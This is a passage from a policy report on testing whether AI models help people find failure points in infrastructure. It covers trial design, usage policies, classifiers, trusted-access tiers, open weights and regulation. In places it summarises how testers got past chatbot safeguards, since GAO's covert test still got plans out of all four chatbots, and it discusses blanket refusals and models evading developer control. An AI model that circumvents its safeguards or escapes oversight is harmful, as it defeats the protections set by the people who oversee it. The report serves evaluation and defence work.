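A stopping rule, like the one GAO set for its chatbot tests, sets in advance when evaluators will end a session or the whole study. In a study of invented systems, evaluators would have an obvious reason to stop if a participant turned to a real facility. Stopping early can hide how far someone would have got, and it can exaggerate an effect if evaluators end a trial as soon as the results look impressive. They should therefore report every use of the safety rule and keep it separate from the statistical plan.

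### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most developed example of how to describe a dangerous test without revealing its contents. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, what was done to get the model's best performance, the model's results, the human baseline and how the results were interpreted. A report can earn one point, half a point or none for each criterion. The standard applies to chemistry and biology benchmarks and gives only provisional advice on uplift trials, but most of its criteria would suit infrastructure with little change.

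Evaluators should publish at least one sample question with its answer, and may black out the sensitive parts. The standard's example hides the organism and the procedure but shows what kind of answer the question requires, roughly how much text is missing, and that the question is of about average difficulty. If evaluators have to withhold more, they show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which adds a statement to the report.

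Under the standard, evaluators should also state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this beforehand. In one of the standard's examples, a score below the 60% that novices achieve is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so more testing is needed.

The standard covers only reporting, so a report can meet all 28 criteria and still describe a bad study. The standard is still useful because readers can't spot a weak control arm if the report doesn't describe it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the criteria to compare developers' recent reports.

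ISED also distinguishes between audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more, and the developer gets the detailed findings it needs to fix its model. People outside these groups who want a sensitive dataset should have a legitimate need for it and be carefully vetted. People without access can still learn how the evaluator made and validated the dataset, perhaps with a few invented examples.

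*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says the strength of a claim should depend on how far other people can check it. Checks range from disclosing what was done, through sharing data and having someone verify them, to repeating the work. A study with a secret answer key can't share everything, so its conclusions deserve more caution even if an independent body has seen the key. Invented systems help because less about them needs to stay secret. An evaluator could publish an entire synthetic grid once no further test depends on it.

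### A defensible study

Here is an invented example of a result in the form that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends: "Among novices working on two synthetic grids for two weeks, access to this model raised the share of correct analyses by 12 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 22), compared with a search engine and ordinary software." The wording makes it clear that the claim doesn't cover experts, real grids or attacks. To support such a claim, a study would need to settle the following points before it starts.

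| Decision | A defensible choice | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Novices matching a stated threat model, all with the same training in using AI; engineers as a separate group | Hong and colleagues trained novices in both arms; an Anthropic trial listed by Gupta and colleagues used 30 experts |
| Arms | Random assignment to a search engine and ordinary software, with or without the model | Hong and colleagues randomised access to AI; Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift relative to conventional tools |
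| Outcome | Correct, supported answers to protective questions about invented systems, marked without knowledge of the arm; refusals counted separately | PowerAgentBench-SS used a hidden key and required checked answers; *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers blinding and refusals |
| Threshold | The smallest rise that would matter, fixed in advance, with enough people to detect it or rule it out | Gupta and colleagues required a gain of at least 10% of the scale; *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks when evaluators set the threshold |
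| Disclosure | Full methods and results in public, a redacted sample question, and the withheld material shown to an independent body | *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides for redaction and outside statements; ISED sets out what each audience should see |

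## Who should have access, and who must test?

An engineer designing an office block may ask an AI model what would happen to the floors above if a particular column failed. A saboteur could ask the same question, and the correct answer would be the same. A model that answers everyone will occasionally help a saboteur, but refusing everyone would deny help to engineers, who almost certainly vastly outnumber saboteurs.

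Those refusals would make infrastructure less safe, because studying possible failures is a routine part of designing buildings and running grids. A large utility could use its own specialists and software instead, but a small town's water or roads department may have neither. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from the US government, industry and five infrastructure sectors. One finding was that differences in resources strongly affect how well operators can adopt AI and manage its risks. Blanket refusals would therefore hurt the operators with the fewest resources most. A saboteur would lose less, because textbooks and free analysis software would still be available.

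Participants at the same workshop worried that AI gives malicious people a cheap way to synthesise information for cyber and physical attacks, so answering every request also carries risks. Developers and governments can limit harmful use in several ways without refusing everyone, but all of these methods have gaps.

### Rules for users

AI companies' usage policies set out what customers may not do with their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a section on infrastructure that bans using the company's products to facilitate the "destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure", and its examples include power grids, water treatment and transport. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, more generally ban "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", as well as terrorism and violence. They name critical infrastructure only in a rule against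 automating high-stakes actions without human review, a rule that concerns AI used to help run a facility.

Both companies' rules depend on the user's purpose. An engineer may check whether a bridge could survive the loss of a member, but asking the same question in order to destroy the bridge violates both companies' rules. Honest customers can learn from the rules what is allowed, and the company can use them as grounds to suspend an account, but the rules don't stop someone who ignores them unless the company finds out.

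The policies also give the companies a large say in who can test their models' safeguards. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids people to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. OpenAI permits research and benchmarking, so a university could probably ask its models questions about protecting an invented grid. But a team testing how well the safeguards work would need the company's permission, or risk losing its account.

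### Filters and monitoring

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text into categories. Developers run classifiers alongside the main model to check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. In monitoring, staff and software look for patterns in a user's activity over a longer period, and the company can then warn the user or close the account.

Classifiers can reliably block standard harmful tasks in a field if the developer has prepared for it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For users with no special permission, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt.

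People who adapt to the safeguards are harder to stop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in its classifiers before and after release, and that the company used these findings to improve the classifiers. In GAO's covert test, safeguards triggered on all four chatbots, but each chatbot still produced a plan.

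Structural questions are harder for a classifier to screen than hacking requests. A hacking program often has features that ordinary programs lack, whereas a calculation of how loads move after a column fails looks the same whoever asks for it. Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one structural question in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and that a classifier blocks 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million questions, it would block nine of the ten harmful ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked question in 1,100 would come from an attacker.

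Monitoring lets a company see a long series of requests, which reveals more about a person's aims than one question does. It may be the only way to notice harmless requests that add up to something dangerous. But the warning can come late, as it did for the company that suspended GAO's investigators after their testing had ended. Monitoring also requires the company to keep and examine engineers' conversations, which some facility owners will not accept for confidential work.

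### Vetting the user

Trusted access means giving vetted users a capability that is limited for everyone else. Because the developer has checked who the person is, it no longer has to guess their purpose from the wording of a question.

The best-developed example comes from cybersecurity. Steffenson recounts in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In April the company started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations, rather than to everyone, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and predicted that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project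 Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, provided that each met Anthropic's security requirements.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals, as Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports. The combined programme has three tiers:

- Defense Access is for work such as investigating incidents and confirming that a suspected flaw is real.
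- Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and only a few verified organisations that test safety systems can have it.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* explains that individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, while certain kinds of business customers can apply for any tier. The usage policy still applies to all of them.

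The 50-task test also covered the first two tiers. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks for a user with Defense Access and none for a user with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. At that level, nearly all the protection comes from the vetting and any monitoring that continues afterwards. The filters would have stopped none of these tasks if an approved employee had turned malicious or a criminal had stolen an approved account.

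Vetting also gives AI companies power over their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. A small utility that fails to get approval may be left with weaker tools than its neighbours. FERC also vets people who want sensitive infrastructure information, but it is a public body and applicants can appeal. Private schemes could also allow appeals.

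Restricting the best model may not hold attackers back for long. Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google, told a House hearing that attackers do not need breakthrough models and can also get results from less sophisticated ones by adding purpose-built software (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026).

### What the cybersecurity precedents achieved

By Anthropic's count, Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Repairs have been much slower, at least in public. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity used Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which counted 37,966 findings by early November, and its public register, which listed 7,349 of them. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained, and the register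 showed 217 of these, about 4%, as fixed.

That percentage probably understates the benefit, because companies that repair their own software need not announce it in Anthropic's register. Still, the register gained 4,613 findings between September and November and only 15 fixes. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand because it had too few people to check them. Some of the work falls on the volunteers who maintain free software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

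In a project more directly about infrastructure, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025 to imitate cyberattacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. Operators can use such exercises to find gaps in their defences, then repeat them to check whether a change has helped. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours with Claude instead of several weeks.

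Like GAO's time comparison, this estimate was made without a control group. The participants were also experts, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do. But the project is a good example of how to organise such work. Anthropic supplied the AI model, and PNNL supplied the specialists and a model plant that an AI company would not have had, so nobody had to experiment on a working facility.

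### Where the analogy breaks

Structural weaknesses take much longer to repair than software flaws, partly because one software fix can go to every user, while engineers have to strengthen bridges one at a time. If an AI model found weaknesses in bridges as quickly as Mythos found flaws in software, bridge owners would have a long list of problems they could not yet fix. They would have to guard that list as carefully as they guard the drawings.

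Findings about structures are also harder to confirm, because engineers can't test a suspected flaw on a spare copy of a bridge, as programmers often can with software. Even experts who simulate failures disagree about how they spread. A false alarm about software takes Stenberg some time to read, but one about a bridge might lead its owner to inspect the site or close the bridge unnecessarily.

The tiers in Anthropic's programme would not transfer easily to structural engineering either. In cybersecurity, an AI developer can help someone confirm a flaw while refusing to help them exploit it. But an engineer needs to know that a part of a structure is critical in order to strengthen it, and a saboteur wants the same information, so there would be little to withhold from users in a "defence only" tier. Restricting AI would also achieve less than in cybersecurity, because ordinary engineering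 software already does most of the calculation.

Other differences make vetting easier. Many places license engineers, facilities have identifiable owners, and regulators already check who may see sensitive drawings. A developer could leave textbook questions and new designs open to everyone, and ask for proof of authority only when a user wants a detailed analysis of an existing facility whose failure would endanger many people. That would spare most engineers the paperwork, but the developer would still need to be able to tell when a question is about a real structure.

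No form of vetting removes the weakness itself. Steffenson, who works at Idaho National Laboratory, thinks Glasswing "may buy time" but will not end the contest between attackers and defenders. The laboratory instead proposes that operators identify the functions that must not fail and redesign the systems behind them to limit the consequences of even a sophisticated attack. Engineers do much the same when they add redundancy to a building. A spare load path protects people whatever an attacker knows, and also protects them from gas explosions and design errors.

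### Controlling data and training

Governments can also restrict access to the data instead of the model. Rules on sensitive energy information limit what every AI system can provide, including those from developers with no safeguards. But these rules don't cover details that are already public, and they can keep engineers from using AI on the files where it would help most.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

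The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. Perhaps Moonshot could have removed more. Much of a model's hacking skill probably also comes from its general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

The same problem would be worse for structures. Finding a structural failure point mostly takes ordinary mechanics, and a model that had not learned mechanics would be useless to engineers. A developer could more sensibly leave leaked drawings or reports on the weaknesses of particular facilities out of the training data. Engineers would lose very little, although a user who had such a document could still give it to the model.

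### What open weights change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Publishing weights affects each control differently.

| Control | Model on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
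|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close, and licence terms are hard to enforce |
| Classifiers and monitoring | The developer checks requests and answers | Whoever runs the model decides whether to check anything |
| Trusted access | Only approved users get the full capability | Everyone who can run the model gets everything it can do |
| Data restrictions | Unpublished details stay out of reach | The effect is the same, because the model never had the details |
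| Removal from training | The model lacks some knowledge | The gap remains, but a skilled user may be able to train the material back in |

Once one developer releases an open model that can do a task well, other companies gain little by limiting the same capability to approved users, and nobody can recall the copies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. On that estimate, trusted access would keep a new general capability restricted for months rather than years. That may be enough time to correct urgent software flaws, but strengthening many bridges would take longer.

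Some control over open models remains in practice. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can apply their own rules and filters.

Open weights can also help protect confidential information. A utility can run an open model on its own computers and use it to read confidential drawings without sending them to anyone. This may be the easiest way for owners with strict confidentiality duties to use AI at all.

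### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the severe dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and the risk of models escaping human control. Neither had a separate category for physical infrastructure. Helping someone hack a power company could count under cybersecurity, but helping them work out how a physical failure would spread did not clearly fit any category.

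Companies revise these lists often, but their 2026 programmes follow the same division. Anthropic's usage policy names schemes for adjusted access in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none in structural or power engineering. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that provides models and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It concentrates on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The company acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, reports that 11 companies have joined and quotes a description of the infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

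The industry's testimony to Congress was similar. At the hearing where Joyce spoke, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, said that current models pose credible risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Meserole proposed AI for cyberdefence, better cybersecurity standards and more information sharing. The Forum's nuclear workshops are an exception because they covered the physical security of facilities.

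Developers have a reasonable argument for leaving structures out of their safety frameworks, which are meant for extreme harm. OpenAI's 2025 version set the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2003 North American blackout cost the United States far less, an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. It is also unproven that a model gives people large uplift in structural analysis, but nobody has run the trial that would settle the question. Developers do not need to add a top-level category to their frameworks to run one.

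### What laws and governments require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A large collapse could meet that threshold, but the model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If someone used a chatbot's structural advice to damage a building, the chatbot's contribution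 would not fit any of these. The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion is sensible as a rule about uplift, but it doesn't account for the time a model can save by putting public facts together.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The chapter mentions infrastructure as a possible target of cyberattacks. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public safety, so a company could choose to add physical infrastructure.

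The code calls for independent evaluators to test the most capable models, with some exceptions, which is more outside scrutiny than California requires. If a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send a first report within two days of learning of it. This reporting duty covers physical damage as well as hacking, but it applies only after the harm has occurred.

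In the United States, an inter-agency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) comes closest to having a mandate for the right test. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2024, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. The announcement listed critical infrastructure separately from cybersecurity. The Energy Department's laboratories have grid engineers and test facilities, so the taskforce had expertise that AI companies lack. However, it could not compel a company to hand over a model, and its broad list of subjects did not commit it to studying structural failure points.

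Congress has concentrated on who might misuse AI. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist groups might use generative AI. The Senate had not voted on it when MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported on it in spring 2026. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The assessments could improve threat models, but they would not require anyone to measure uplift, and a bill about terrorist groups may not cover a lone saboteur. GAO has also accepted the House request for a review of AI and terrorism, though in spring 2026 it was still waiting for available staff.

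The newest commitments are voluntary and come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures without asking whether those procedures cover the right dangers. Unless the standards mention physical infrastructure, a company could pass its audit without testing whether its models help people find structural failure points.

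Governments' record suggests that requiring risk assessments is not enough. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess AI risks every year. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) compared the first 17 assessments with six basic activities, from documenting the method to matching each risk with a remedy. None fully covered all six. All identified uses of AI in their sectors, but most did not fully identify the risks. None fully evaluated how serious the risks were, so none could properly match remedies to them.

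The order's wording may also have drawn attention away from attackers. Crichton and colleagues quote it as requiring the agencies to consider how "deploying AI" might make infrastructure more vulnerable, which mainly concerns AI that operators install themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the yearly assessments.

None of these laws and commitments clearly requires anyone to test whether AI models help people identify structural failure points. The PNNL project suggests a way to divide the work. Developers could supply the models, with and without safeguards, and national laboratories could build the synthetic test systems and keep the answer keys. Facility owners could judge whether the tasks resemble real engineering. A government institute should run the trial, or at least check it, because developers have a commercial interest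 in the result. The accord's minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027, are the next opportunity to make such a test an expectation.
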